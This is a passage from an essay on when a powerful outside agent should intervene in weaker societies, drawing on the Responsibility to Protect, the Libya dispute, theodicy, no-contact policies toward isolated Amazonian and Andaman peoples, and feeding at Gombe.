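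If the observer can kill the bacterium from orbit without hurting anyone, its inaction looks a lot like that man's. If it could stop the plague only by burning a district with healthy people still inside, it would be like Foot's rescue party with somebody trapped on the road. The distinction therefore gives a strong reason against interventions that kill but hardly any against a cure.

The distinction also becomes harder to draw the longer a strong agent has been involved. To say that the observer merely allowed a death, we need to know what would have happened if it had never come. That is easy enough in its first year, but after a century of diverting storms and killing rats, the observer may be partly responsible for the city's size and its people's lack of immunity. Leaving then would be closer to withdrawing help that people rely on than to never offering it.

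### Thresholds that states have written down

After the genocide in Rwanda in 1994 and NATO's bombing campaign over Kosovo in 1999, which the UN Security Council had not authorised, the Canadian government set up the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty. Its job was to work out when outsiders may use force to protect another country's people. Its report, *The Responsibility to Protect* (2001), starts from non-intervention, which it compares to the medical rule of first doing no harm. It argues that each state has the primary responsibility for protecting its own people, and that other states take on this responsibility if it can't or won't. They may go to war only if they meet six criteria. The commission wrote these for armies, but they partly fit the observer.

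| Criterion | What the commission required | How the plague case compares |
|---|---|---|
| Right authority | A request to the Security Council before any action | Nobody has authority over both the observer and the port |
| Just cause | Large-scale loss of life or ethnic cleansing, under way or imminent | The plague probably qualifies |
| Right intention | A primary purpose of halting or averting suffering, preferably with the victims' support | Nobody can check the observer's motives, and it can't ask the victims without making contact |
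| Last resort | Reasonable grounds for thinking that milder measures would fail | A hint to a physician might be enough |
| Proportional means | The least force, for the shortest time, that will do the job | Killing the bacterium passes, but governing the port probably doesn't |
| Reasonable prospects | A fair chance of success, with results no worse than those of inaction | The observer's power helps, if it has foreseen the consequences correctly |

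The commission declined to put a number on "large scale". It ruled out war to end racial discrimination, free political prisoners or reverse a coup, though it thought sanctions might suit such cases. It did allow military intervention in overwhelming natural catastrophes that a government is unable or unwilling to deal with. It also allowed outsiders to act before the killing starts if they have clear evidence that it is coming, because otherwise they would have to wait for a genocide to begin before they could stop it.

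The commission accepted that the requirement of reasonable prospects would probably rule out war against any major power, because such a war would do more harm than good. It answered the charge of double standards by saying that being unable to intervene everywhere is no reason never to intervene. But the weaker a society is, the more easily a stronger one can convince itself that a rescue will succeed, so a very large capability gap removes the obstacle that keeps would-be rescuers out of most countries.

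World leaders adopted a narrower version at a UN summit in 2005. The United Nations' *About the Responsibility to Protect* gives the text, which covers genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. Governments said they were prepared to act together through the Security Council, case by case, if peaceful means were inadequate and national authorities "manifestly fail" to protect their populations. They left out natural catastrophes. They also left out the commission's request that permanent members of the Council not use their vetoes in such cases, and its suggestions for what to do if the Council failed to act. The observer could therefore appeal to the commission's account of just cause but not to the 2005 commitment, which doesn't cover harm caused by a bacterium.

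### The dispute over Libya

The Security Council applied the idea in March 2011. An uprising against Muammar Qaddafi, Libya's ruler for four decades, had turned into a civil war, and his forces were advancing on Benghazi, the rebels' main city. The Council authorised force to protect civilians. Western and Arab air forces, soon under NATO command, bombed government forces until October, when rebels captured and killed Qaddafi.

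Daalder and Stavridis, then the American ambassador to NATO and the alliance's top commander, called NATO's Libya campaign "a model intervention" and believed it had saved tens of thousands of lives without a single allied casualty. But in the Belfer Center's *Lessons from Libya*, the political scientist Alan Kuperman estimates that it made the war about six times as long and at least seven times as deadly. When NATO stepped in, about 1,000 people had died and the rebels were retreating, and Kuperman thinks the war was about to end. NATO's help let the rebels fight on for another seven months, in which at least 7,000 more people died.

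Kuperman also doubts that a massacre was coming. In Misurata, where the early fighting was worst, Human Rights Watch counted 949 people wounded in the first seven weeks, and only 30 were women or children, so government forces seem to have been aiming mostly at fighters. According to Kuperman, they had not carried out a massacre in any town they had already retaken.

In *Everyone says the Libya intervention was a failure. They're wrong*, Hamid defends the intervention using death tolls similar to Kuperman's, between 1,000 and 2,000 before the operation and about 8,000 during it. NATO's bombs killed at least 72 civilians. Hamid expects that without NATO neither side would have won and Libya would have ended up like Syria, where more than 400,000 people had died. The civil war that began in Libya in May 2014 had killed about 4,500 people in 22 months. Hamid and Kuperman roughly agree on how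 many people died in 2011 but disagree about how many would have died without the intervention.

The comparison with Syria is weaker than it looks. Libya had less than a third of Syria's population. In a reply, the Cato Institute adds that the United States had helped Syria's rebels, so Syria doesn't show what happens when outsiders stay away. If Libya's rebels had held on alone, the institute would expect deaths to continue at roughly the 2011 rate, about a fifth of Syria's annual toll. Libya's losses have also grown, and *Syndemic geographic patterns of integrated diseases during the Libyan armed conflict* reports that armed conflict there has killed more than 60,000 people since 2011. Hamid blames the later fighting on outsiders who neglected Libya after Qaddafi was gone. But the commission had made rebuilding part of the responsibility to protect, so by its standard the neglect was also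 a failure of the intervention.

Kuperman's alternative history is also a guess. Qaddafi had promised to cleanse the country house by house, and his conduct in smaller towns doesn't prove that he would have spared Benghazi, the rebels' capital. Taking the city might not have ended the war, either.

In 2016, a British parliamentary committee mostly sided with the critics. According to The Nation's *The UK's Devastating New Report on NATO's Regime-Change War in Libya*, the committee found that the available evidence did not support the claim that Qaddafi would have ordered a massacre in Benghazi. It also noted that his forces had retreated forty miles within a day of the first French air strikes. If the purpose was to save the city, the campaign had achieved it by then, and the other seven months need a separate justification. Hamid argues that nobody could protect civilians while Qaddafi was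 still making war on them. But Kuperman says the rebels repeatedly refused government offers of a ceasefire and NATO kept helping them.

Kuperman's broadest argument is that rebels who expect outsiders to step in when a government commits atrocities have a reason to provoke some. The prospect of rescue can therefore lead to deaths even where no rescue comes. An observer that nobody knows about would not create this incentive, which is one advantage of helping in secret. That advantage would fade once people noticed that miraculous cures kept happening.

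### Whether interventions save lives

One war can't show whether interventions usually save lives, and comparisons across many wars give mixed results. The Peace Research Institute Frankfurt's *Humanitarian military interventions from 1947 to 2005* summarises a study of 31 cases by its researchers Thorsten Gromes and Matthias Dembinski. They found that interventions neither shortened nor lengthened wars and genocides. They saw little evidence that killing declined afterwards, and countries were no less likely to relapse into violence.

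In *Conflict escalation during neutral and biased humanitarian military interventions*, Saeed (2022) sorted a later set of 41 cases from the same researchers by whom the interveners fought. In 20 neutral cases they acted against all violent parties, in 12 mainly against rebels, and in 9 mainly against the government. Countries with neutral interventions had less violence in later years than other conflict-affected countries. Average daily battle deaths fell in 13 of the 15 neutral cases with figures from before and during the intervention. Countries where interveners fought mainly against rebels had more violence. Saeed suggests that when outsiders take a side, fighting becomes easier for that side, so it fights more.

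Saeed found that interventions against governments were associated with less violence one and two years later, but more after three years. Libya fits this pattern, with about 3,900 battle deaths in 2011, 36 in 2013 and more than 1,400 in 2014. But the finding is weak evidence, because Saeed had few such cases and one estimate implies that an intervention changed a probability by more than 100 percentage points, which is impossible.

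Other research supports the results for neutral missions. In *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace*, Walter, Howard and Fortna (2020) reviewed many statistical studies and found a strong link between peacekeepers and lower violence.

The worst atrocities follow a different pattern. *How very massive atrocities end* (Conley and Hazlett, 2021) examined all 43 since 1945 that killed at least 50,000 civilians. In 37 per cent, the killers completed their plan. In 26 per cent, an armed opponent drove them from power, and in the remaining 37 per cent they switched to a strategy without mass atrocities. Foreign armies were the main cause of only four endings, three of which involved regime change. Neutral peacekeepers were not the main cause of any.

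These findings are compatible because peacekeepers normally need the consent of the people they police, and a government intent on extermination is unlikely to give it. An intervener that refuses to take sides may be good at calming a war that both sides are tired of, but unable to help people whose own government is trying to kill them all.

Interveners also choose where to go, which distorts all such comparisons. Intervention will look harmful if they pick the worst wars, and helpful if they arrive when the killing is already subsiding. In Saeed's data, deaths in Rwanda fell from about 5,500 a day before the 1994 intervention to about 730 a day during it, but the killers had already murdered most of their victims by the time it began.

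A far more capable agent might avoid some of these failures, perhaps by disabling the weapons on every side or by removing the victims from danger without arming anybody. But it would still need to know what would happen if it stayed away, and even in hindsight, experts can't agree on what would have happened in Libya without the intervention.

### When to wait: an invented example

Suppose the observer has an untested treatment that might end the plague. The numbers here are invented. Success is worth 100. Failure costs 300, because a failed treatment would poison the farmland for good. Acting also costs the people 10 in lost self-determination, whether or not the treatment works. The chance of success is 0.8, and doing nothing counts as zero. The expected value of acting now, meaning the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities, is

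0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 − 10 = 10

So acting now is slightly better than never acting. But suppose that waiting would reveal for certain whether the treatment works. The observer would then use it only if it did, and would never poison the farmland. People die in the meantime, so a delayed success is worth some smaller amount, *b*. Waiting is worth

0.8 × (*b* − 10)

This is more than 10 whenever *b* is more than 22.5.

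| Value of a delayed success (*b*) | Acting now | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (the delay costs nothing) | 10 | 72 |
| 60 | 10 | 40 |
| 22.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 15 | 10 | 4 |

The observer should wait even if the delay destroys three-quarters of the good it could have done, mainly because the worst outcome is very bad and permanent. If the observer could clean the soil after a failure, reducing the loss to only 30, acting now would be worth 64, and waiting would be better only if *b* were above 90.

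The observer also has to learn something by waiting. If it learned nothing, it would face the same risk later with less to gain, and it would have done better to act at once. An agent that studies a dying city for years, with no idea what finding would change its mind, can't defend the delay by appealing to what it might learn.

Delay is irreversible when people die during it. At the rate in Saeed's figures for Rwanda, more than 38,000 people would have died during a week spent gathering evidence. In such a case *b* soon drops below 22.5, and the agent should act on what it already knows, provided the odds still favour acting at all. The plague is slower and will take three years to reach every large city, so the agent has time to try the treatment on one infected ship, but not to study the port for a decade.

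### Why an all-powerful God might not step in

None of these reasons for waiting would apply to an agent that knew everything and could not fail. Philosophers of religion have long argued about such an agent, because plagues and massacres seem hard to reconcile with a good and all-powerful God. Any reason God might have for restraint cannot depend on the risk of error.

The philosopher Richard Swinburne argues in *Providence and the Problem of Evil* (1998) and other works that God wanted people to have real responsibility for one another, which they can have only if they are able to do serious harm as well as good. He compares God to a father who asks his elder son to look after his younger one. If the father watched every move and stepped in at the first mistake, the elder son would have no real share in the work. Swinburne also thinks disease is useful because people learn from it how to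 hurt and how to heal. He adds that God, as the source of people's existence, has rights over them that strangers lack.

John Hick, in *Evil and the God of Love* (1966), argues that God made the world as a place for people to grow, not as a comfortable home. If bullets turned to air and every fall ended softly, nobody would need courage or compassion. Hick thinks goodness people have struggled for is worth more than goodness they were born with, much as Mill thought people value the freedom they have fought for. Hick admits that suffering often crushes people instead of improving them, so he relies on a life after death in which everyone can finish growing.

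The American philosopher James Sterba replied in *Is a Good God Logically Possible?* (2019) that a good government leaves its citizens free to make many bad choices but tries to stop murder and torture, and that nobody thinks this ruins their characters. Stopping a murderer takes away a freedom he should not have and protects a much more important freedom of his victim. God could likewise let people form wicked plans and begin to carry them out, then prevent only the worst results.

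One worry is that people would stop helping each other if God always stepped in. Sterba suggests that when someone tried to help but couldn't prevent all the harm, God could prevent the rest. When nobody tried, God could prevent most of the harm and leave a small part for which the bystanders would be responsible. Sterba concludes that a good God would do at least this much, and that since the worst evils do happen, no good and all-powerful God exists.

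Swinburne would probably answer that responsibility for trivial things is not worth much. It is also unclear where God should stop, because once the worst evils were gone, people would regard the next ones down as the worst. But an agent can start intervening without knowing exactly where to stop. Hick and Swinburne give good reasons to allow hardship and responsibility, but much weaker reasons to allow genocide.

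### Powerful but fallible agents

The observer has less justification than God for allowing suffering. It did not create the people in the port, so it has no parental rights over them, and it can't offer the dead another life in which to benefit from what they suffered. Hick's argument may justify letting a society work through a failed harvest or a bad constitution, which people survive and learn from, but not letting a third of the population die so that the rest may grow. Part of Swinburne's argument still holds, because people need to run their own affairs with real consequences. That is a reason to stay out of the port's politics and to leave its physicians plenty to discover.

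But unlike God, the observer can be wrong. Sterba's requirement applies to evils that an agent can easily prevent, and the observer may not know whether prevention is easy. In the invented example, acting at once is better than never acting only if the chance of success is above 0.775. If the observer believes the chance is 0.8 but it is really 0.77, the expected value of acting at once is −2, not 10. Few agents know their own reliability that precisely, and NATO governments misjudged much of what would happen in Libya.

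An agent may be mistaken about its motives as well as its abilities. Human interveners can ask a court, a parliament or the Security Council to check them, while the observer has only its own judgment of itself. It should therefore prefer help that is small, testable and easy to stop, even when it calculates that a larger intervention has a higher expected value. It could treat one infected ship this week. If the crew recovered and nothing else went wrong, it would have little reason left to withhold the cure from the port.

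## What happened when governments decided not to contact isolated peoples?

Several governments have faced a real version of the observer's choice. They must decide whether to approach Indigenous groups in South America, Asia and the Pacific that avoid all outsiders. Unlike the people of the port, these groups generally know that a stronger society exists, and many keep away because of what earlier outsiders did to them. Officials therefore use "contact" more narrowly, to mean the start of regular peaceful dealings. A state can send doctors, soldiers or road crews into the forest at any time, and the people living there can do little except hide or shoot arrows.

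### Why Brazil stopped seeking contact

For most of the twentieth century, Brazilian officials went looking for isolated peoples. Superinteressante's *Por que o Brasil não faz contato com povos indígenas isolados?* traces this policy to the Indian Protection Service, which from 1910 sent expeditions to "pacify" and "integrate" them. The service closed in 1967 after accusations of corruption, violence and genocide. Its replacement, the Indigenous affairs agency Funai, still employed *sertanistas*, backwoods explorers who tried to arrange peaceful first meetings.

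Even when the meetings went well, people died afterwards. Priscilla Oliveira, an anthropologist at the campaign group Survival International, says half of a people commonly died in the first year, even though the expeditions brought doctors and medicine. The sertanista Sydney Possuelo took part in contact with seven peoples and reports that all seven lost land, language and independence as well as lives. He helped to reverse the policy, and in 1987 Funai stopped seeking contact. The demand for restraint came largely from people who had made contact themselves and seen the results.

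Since then, Funai's field teams have tried to protect isolated groups without meeting them. They work out where a group lives from the traces it leaves, and try to keep intruders away. In 2024, according to Briefly's *The loggers and ranchers are closing in*, agents walked more than 60 miles through the forest to check on the Kawahiva. They found a freshly woven basket, a child's footprints and tree trunks cut open for honey a few hours earlier. Funai has 114 records of isolated groups but has confirmed only 29 of them, so it sometimes has to defend land for people who may not be there.

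According to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why did uncontacted Awá tribe members visit an outpost in Brazil?*, anyone entering an isolated group's territory needs Funai's permission and up-to-date vaccinations, must not have flu, measles or similar illnesses, and may not disturb the group's shelters, tools or food remains. Isolated people are Brazilian citizens with full rights, but the state does not prosecute them for shooting at miners who invade their territory.

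The policy changes when isolated people come out of the forest. Funai then activates a contingency plan, sends a team to try to communicate, and offers vaccines and medicine if the people agree. Earlier expeditions used machetes and axes as bait. Agents may now leave them in the forest when a group has been approaching villages to look for tools, so that the group doesn't need to come closer.

A case from February 2025 shows how one request can lead to a much larger intervention. UOL's *Desmatamento se aproxima de povos isolados na Amazônia brasileira* (2025) reports that a young man walked into a riverside community in the Mamoriá Grande region because his fire had gone out. Funai's agents gave him food and medical care and helped him return to where he had come from. A few days later they found him still there with a woman and a baby about a year old. The family had failed to move to higher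 ground before the rains and had little to eat. The agents decided to go into the forest to help, and the family camped beside them. Health workers gave the family vitamins and ran tests, and the agents fished for them, though neither side spoke the other's language.

Brazil has occasionally tried to initiate contact with groups that were close to disappearing. Walker, Kesler and Hill (2016), in *Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?*, mention attempts to contact a small Kawahiva band and a man in Rondônia who was the last of his people. The man drove Funai's agents off with arrows. The agents eventually stopped trying, left him tools and seeds, and guarded his land until he died in 2022. They could protect him without his agreement, but they would have needed it to treat him for an illness.

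### Keeping other people out

Peru has also protected isolated peoples by law since 2006, but the protection has gaps. Feather (2015) pointed out in *Isolated tribes*, a letter to *Science*, that Peru had opened about a third of one people's reserve to gas extraction. CTI (2026), a Brazilian organisation that works with Indigenous peoples, described a study of a corridor of more than 16 million hectares on the border between Peru and Brazil. Oil and gas projects, logging concessions, mines and roads there overlap with land that isolated peoples use.

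Peru had a general policy of no contact with isolated peoples, but some of the Mashco Piro, nomadic hunter-gatherers in the south-east, began to appear on riverbanks and take food and tools from villages. In May 2015, an arrow killed a young villager. That summer, the government announced that trained speakers of a related language would try to talk to one band and find out why it kept appearing. Officials still described their general policy as no contact, even though meetings were clearly taking place. In 2024, according to Mongabay, dozens of Mashco Piro came out onto a riverbank a few miles from logging concessions.

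India's policy towards the Sentinelese, who live on North Sentinel in the Andaman Islands, has been easier to enforce. From the late 1960s, officials and anthropologists visited with coconuts and other gifts, and in 1991 some islanders took coconuts from the visitors' hands. The government still ended the visits later that decade. It bans outsiders from approaching the island and patrols the sea around it. After the tsunami of 2004 it sent a helicopter to check for survivors, and a man on the beach aimed an arrow at it, a sign that some islanders had survived. When the islanders killed an American missionary who landed illegally in 2018, the police did not go ashore to recover his body.

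India had a warning in the Great Andamanese of nearby islands. They numbered around 5,000 when the British arrived in 1858, and Survival International's *World Health Day* reported that only 52 were left. Isolation is also easier to protect on one small island that a coastguard can watch and nobody needs to cross. The Mashco Piro, by contrast, share rivers with villages and forest with timber companies. India has been less careful where it wants the land. The government plans a port, an airport and a city on Great Nicobar, home to the mostly isolated Shompen.

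A government that leaves a people alone does little for them unless it also stops others from moving onto their land. Mill made a similar argument about foreign intervention in Hungary. In Brazil and Peru, though, the intruders are mostly the state's own citizens, and sometimes companies acting with its permission.

The most complete attempt to measure these threats is *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (October 2025), by the campaigning organisation Survival International. The organisation counted at least 196 isolated peoples or groups in ten countries, 124 of them in Brazil. It found that logging threatened nearly 65 per cent of all the groups counted, and missionaries more than one in six. It forecast that almost half could be wiped out within ten years if nothing changed.

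The count is plausible, since the Brazilian part is close to Funai's 114 records, though most of those remain unconfirmed. Survival earlier estimated that there were about 100 groups worldwide. It attributes the better documentation of recent decades to monitoring and growing pressure on the forests, not to a rise in the number of groups. The forecast is harder to assess. Daniel Aristizabal, secretary of an international working group on isolated peoples, told Mongabay that he lacked the information to endorse it, though he agreed that the world was at a tipping point. Survival wants governments to act, which gives it a reason to emphasise the worst outcome. The forecast could still be right, but the figure is better read as a count of groups under severe threat than as a prediction of how many will die out.

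### How many people contact has killed

*Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia* (Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill, 2015) has the best numbers on deaths after contact. It draws on ethnographies and other records of 117 epidemics, which struck 59 societies between 1875 and 2008 and killed more than 11,000 people. Measles, influenza and malaria accounted for three-quarters of the recorded diseases. In the median epidemic, 32 people out of 180 died within a year. The average death rate was 25 per cent a year, and the worst was 97 per cent.

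These epidemics were so severe partly because the societies were small. Measles can't persist in a village of 180 people, because it soon runs out of people to infect. By the time it returns, most of those who survived the last outbreak may have died of old age, and almost nobody is immune. Adults and children then fall ill together, leaving no one to find food or look after the sick. The researchers could not determine whether genetic differences also play a part, but they thought the rapid fall in death rates pointed to immunity, health care and living conditions.

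To measure that fall, they fitted a statistical model in which *m* is the share of the population that dies in a year, *s* is the number of years since the first sustained peaceful contact, and *t* is the calendar year:

ln(*m*) = −1.422 − 0.031*s* − 0.016(*t* − 1963)

With *s* at zero, the model gives a death rate of 24 per cent for a people first contacted in 1963 and about 10 per cent for one first contacted in 2015. Once a society is in contact, both terms change together, so the expected death rate halves roughly every fifteen years.

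Walker and colleagues took this as good news for future contacts, provided that medical care starts at once. But the latest first contact in their sample was in 1987, so their figure for 2015 extrapolates 28 years beyond it. They also note that every epidemic since 2000 killed under 5 per cent. There were only four, two of them hepatitis, and all struck peoples who had been in contact for at least 13 years. They left out some deadly missionary contacts because the records were too poor. Even a death rate of 10 per cent would mean 18 deaths in a group of 180.

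Survival International gives a much higher toll, saying that disease typically kills more than 80 per cent of newly contacted peoples in the Brazilian Amazon. The two figures measure different things, because one is a yearly rate in a single epidemic and the other is a total over a longer period. Four epidemics that each killed a quarter of the survivors would leave about a third of the original population, so it would take more than four to kill 80 per cent. Survival's figure probably describes the bad cases better than the average one.

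The Nukak of Colombia are among the best-documented recent cases, and nobody planned their contact. They are nomads, and coca farmers were moving into their forest. Missionaries had worked with the eastern groups for years, but the Nukak became widely known only in April 1988, when 41 of them walked into the town of Calamar. Peña Riveros (2021), in *Nükak*, links their arrival to the spread of coca farming and to reprisals after Nukak had taken a settler's child. According to another account, from Uniandes, which draws on Colombia's Constitutional Court, they came for medical help because their people were dying of flu caught from settlers.

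In the first five years after contact, about 40 per cent of the Nukak died, mostly from respiratory illnesses that began as flu. In WRM's *Colombia*, the anthropologist Dany Mahecha reports that most of the dead were over forty or under five. The deaths left many orphans, and some thirty children and young people went to live with farming families. They also broke the transmission of skills and rituals between generations. Population figures are rough because the usual starting number, at least 1,200, is a missionary estimate. Los Angeles Times (2003) compares it with a Health Ministry count of about 380 fifteen years later.

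Part of the harm to the Nukak came from officials' fear of doing harm. According to *Los nükak* (Mahecha and Franky, 2011), people imagined the Nukak as an untouched people living in a generous forest, and so regarded any intervention as destructive. For the first ten years the authorities mostly avoided the problem, and they continued to hold back even though by 1995 every Nukak group was dealing with settlers and so was no longer untouched. When the missionaries' station closed in 1996, nobody replaced its health service, and illness and death rose to their highest level since the first five years.

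### The dispute over controlled contact

In June 2015, the anthropologists Robert Walker and Kim Hill, two of the researchers behind the mortality study, called for a change of policy in *Protecting isolated tribes*, an editorial in *Science* (Walker and Hill, 2015). They argued that isolated populations were not viable in the long run, that a well-designed contact could be quite safe, and that governments were failing in their duty if they refused to allow one.

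Walker and Hill's evidence that contact can be safe came partly from Hill's fieldwork. In 1978, missionaries and anthropologists met a band of 25 Ache in Paraguay, fed the sick, and injected antibiotics when infections turned into pneumonia. One person died. The following year a missionary family contacted another 35 Ache and stayed with them, and none died. But other teams left too early. Missionaries cared well for the Yora in Peru for up to six months, then went on leave, and dozens of people died within weeks. Much the same happened at an Ache community in 1975. Survival International (2015) replied that Walker and Hill's own examples included catastrophes. Walker and Hill can fairly answer that people died when the care stopped, but that means safe contact requires years or decades of commitment from organisations that tend to run out of money and patience.

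To test whether isolated peoples were surviving, Walker and colleagues used satellite images to track the gardens and village clearings of eight groups over 10 to 14 years. They estimated populations at roughly nine people per hectare of cleared land. One group had about 400 members and was growing, while the other seven each had fewer than 120 and showed no sizeable growth. The researchers recommended a policy that varies by case.

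| | Population growing | Population not growing |
|---|---|---|
| Contact would be well organised | Keep the isolation and watch from a distance | Make contact |
| Contact would be badly organised | Keep the isolation and watch from a distance | Improve protection and the plan for contact |

The satellite study shows that several groups are so small that one epidemic or massacre could wipe them out, but it doesn't show that they are dying out. Most had no clear trend, and one of the seven was clearing slightly more land each year. A group's clearings can also shrink while its numbers stay the same, because a group under pressure may give up gardening and live by hunting. The method can't detect full-time hunter-gatherers such as the Awá.

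It did detect one warning sign. In 2008 the Txapanawa, a group of about 40 people who had moved from Peru into Brazil, began clearing less land. They approached outsiders themselves in June 2014, and Brazilian officials said afterwards that nobody had died. This supports Walker and Hill's belief that modern medicine can make contact much safer. The existing policy also worked as intended here, because the Txapanawa chose when to make contact.

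The critics doubted that governments could keep control of a planned contact. Funai's specialists rejected the proposal in an open letter with 18 signatories, reported by Griffin. Survival International's *Brazilian experts blast US academics’ call for uncontacted tribes* quotes them as writing that "there is never absolute control in contact situations," which they thought was true even for well-equipped teams. Feather expected oil companies, loggers and governments to take over the process to get at the land. Walker and Hill believed instead that a people's rights become easier to defend after contact. The record supports both views to some extent. The Nukak had a legal reserve but still lost much of the use of it to coca farmers and armed groups. The Korubo of western Brazil were somewhat safer from outsiders after contact but caught new diseases, according to The Guardian.

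AIDESEP, the main organisation of Indigenous peoples in the Peruvian Amazon, called the proposal arrogant and irresponsible, according to Survival International's *Amazon Indians demand*. It held that a people should decide for itself how to live. Survival described the plan as forced contact, which isn't quite fair, since Walker and colleagues say that if a people refuses peaceful contact, the government should strengthen protection of its land. But a team has to approach before anyone can refuse contact, and the approach may bring in the virus.

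Survival's rule is that "no contact means no consent, and no consent means no contact", which in practice counts silence as a refusal. The rule works well against a mining company, which should not be there without permission. It is less helpful for a vaccine, because nobody can offer one without the exposure that makes it necessary.

Some isolated peoples leave crossed spears or traps on their paths, and others shoot at outsiders. They are clearly refusing something, but it is harder to tell whether they refuse outsiders in general or the kind they have met. Walker and his colleagues report that people they interviewed after contact unanimously said they had stayed away mostly out of fear, and had wanted to trade, especially for steel tools. Survival quotes Wamaxuá Awá, who once lived in isolation in Brazil, as saying that the outside has nothing to offer. Walker's team and Survival each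 chose whom to quote, and neither could interview the people who died.

The editorial's proposal makes most sense for a tiny group that faces imminent destruction, in a country able to pay doctors for decades. It is a much weaker reason to contact other isolated groups. A government that can't find the money to keep loggers out of a reserve may not find the money for doctors either, and it can't undo a badly planned contact.

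### The Awá who asked for food

In November 2026, a group of isolated Awá people in Brazil approached outsiders themselves. Residents of the Arariboia Indigenous Territory, in the state of Maranhão, saw the group nearby on the 15th. The next day it appeared at the edge of the forest, close to a Funai post and the Guajajara village of Tawari. AP's *Rare encounter with isolated Indigenous people in Brazil raises concerns* gives the official preliminary figure of around 20 people, while El Pingüino's *Grupo de indígenas awá en aislamiento voluntario sale de la selva* (2026) also cites a count of about 15.

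Guajajara villagers filmed the meeting. The Awá men held their bows upright without aiming them, and women and children stood behind them. After about a minute, some of the Awá held out their arms and spoke. According to Survival, they wanted yams. The villagers gave them food and some utensils, and they went back into the forest. In Superinteressante's *O que sabemos sobre o contato de indígenas awás isolados na Amazônia*, a Guajajara leader said the two languages were too different for the groups to understand each other. The request for yams therefore probably depended on gestures.

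The villagers were alarmed by how thin some of the visitors looked. Coapima, which represents Indigenous peoples in Maranhão, told reporters that the children and old people in particular showed obvious signs of severe weight loss, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Indígenas isolados há décadas aparecem em aldeia no MA pela 1ª vez* (2026). But no doctor had published a diagnosis of malnutrition, and no one knew why the visitors had come. Survival suspected that loggers, hunters and ranchers had damaged the forest they live from. This is plausible, since the territory has a long history of invasion, but the visitors may also have wanted tools. Some headlines called it a first contact, although Caraota Digital's *Estas son las imágenes que sorprendieron en redes sociales en Brasil* (2026) cites records of Awá families in the region making contact up to the 1990s.

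After the visit, the government continued to treat the group as isolated. It set up a situation room to coordinate its response, sent Funai staff and Indigenous health workers, and restricted access to the area. The Guajajara chiefs had asked for outsiders to stay away because any visitor might bring an infection. The Ministry of Indigenous Peoples said that its policy was still not to encourage contact, and that a brief encounter did not mean the Awá had chosen a permanent relationship.

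Some Awá came near the villages again on the 17th, and on 20 November Survival's Brazilian branch said that some were still interacting with the Guajajara. Metrotoday's *Gli Awá chiedono cibo, il Brasile attiva la protezione sanitaria* (2026) reports this update and adds that Funai and health staff were in the area.

A request like this weakens the case for keeping away. The Awá had already risked infection by coming, so refusing them food would have protected them very little. Their visit also let the health workers offer care without searching the forest for them. But a request for yams is not a request for a clinic or a new home, and the government was right to read it narrowly. If the Awá came out hungry because intruders had emptied the forest of game, food would help for a week or two, but removing the intruders would help far more. Sarah Shenker, who heads Survival's Brazilian branch,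 said she would rather have had no pictures of the Awá, because that would have meant they were living undisturbed.

An earlier Awá case shows how help can grow beyond what anyone asked for. At the end of 2014, loggers closed in on two women and a teenage boy living in isolation elsewhere in Maranhão. Superinteressante reports that the three asked for shelter in a settled Awá village, but a villager quoted in Correio Braziliense's *Quem são os awá, grupo indígena isolado que fez contato* (2026) remembers telling them to come or the loggers would kill them. Health workers vaccinated all three, and the women went to the state capital for treatment for tuberculosis, which might otherwise have killed them. The boy settled in and married, but the women missed their usual food and fled back to the forest after a year. One died within days. Months later, searchers found the other weak and confused.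 She agreed to return to the village but told her relatives that she had come to dread medicine and was tired of outsiders handling her.

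## What has intervening in the lives of wild animals shown?

People who study or protect wild animals also have to decide how close to get. Apes, like isolated peoples, catch infections from visitors, though they can't ask for food in words or reject a policy. Scientists have followed some groups of apes for more than half a century, so there are much better records of what happened after outsiders arrived than there are for isolated peoples.

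### Bananas and vaccine at Gombe

When Jane Goodall began watching the chimpanzees of Gombe in 1960, in what is now Tanzania, they ran away from her. A few years later she started putting out bananas. The chimpanzees came into camp to eat them, and she learned to recognise individuals and follow their families. Her team later rationed the fruit by putting it in boxes that staff could open and close from a distance.

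In 1966, a paralysing disease that was almost certainly polio spread among the chimpanzees, after cases among people in the district. Goodall's team obtained an oral vaccine and gave it to the animals in bananas. About six chimpanzees died, and several survivors had paralysed limbs. Nobody knows how many the vaccine saved, because the team had no unvaccinated group for comparison. The team could hardly have vaccinated wild chimpanzees without the feeding station, but the station also drew animals from a wide area to one spot, where they could infect each other more easily.

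The community later split in two. From 1974 to 1978, males from the park's Kasekela area raided neighbouring territories and killed half a dozen of their former companions (Duke Today, 2018).

The anthropologist Margaret Power argued in *The Egalitarians* (1991) that the researchers had caused this violence by rationing bananas. She thought rationing had frustrated the chimpanzees and changed their whole society, producing dominant males, closed groups and territorial behaviour as well as killing. The primatologist Richard Wrangham had found in 1974 that Gombe's chimpanzees and baboons were more aggressive at the feeding area than when foraging elsewhere. Others suggested that two communities had existed all along and the bananas had only brought them together. In 2018, Joseph Feldblum, Anne Pusey and colleagues instead traced the split to a struggle among a few top males over status and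 mates.

### Whether feeding caused the killing

Gombe alone can't settle the question, because we can't know how the same chimpanzees would have behaved if people hadn't fed them bananas. Wilson, Boesch and colleagues (2014), in *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies*, therefore compared 18 chimpanzee communities, which researchers had watched for a combined 426 years. They compiled records of 152 killings. Observers saw 58 of them and inferred another 41 from strong evidence, such as a body covered in bite wounds. The main analysis excluded the other 53, which were only suspected.

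If human disturbance causes chimpanzees to kill each other, they should do so more often where people have fed them, where the protected area is small, and where people have hunted animals or damaged the forest. If killing is instead an evolved way to get rid of rivals, it should depend more on the number of males in a community and the population density. Wilson and colleagues fitted 16 statistical models with different combinations of these factors. The best model used only the number of males and the population density, and had 6.8 times as much support as the model based on human impact. The highest rate of killing was at Ngogo in Uganda, where nobody had fed the chimpanzees, and there were no killings at Bossou in Guinea, the site that people had altered most.

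The anthropologist Brian Ferguson thought these measures of human impact were too crude. In Scientific American's *Anthropologist Brian Ferguson Challenges Claim that Chimp Violence is Adaptive*, he points out that logging can ruin the food supply in one forest and improve it in another, which a four-point scale for habitat damage can't show. Chimpanzees may live more densely because people have cleared the surrounding land, so population density in the best model may partly reflect human impact. The killings are also very unevenly spread. By Ferguson's count, 59 per cent of killings of adult chimpanzees by other communities happened in ten years of conflict at Gombe and Ngogo.

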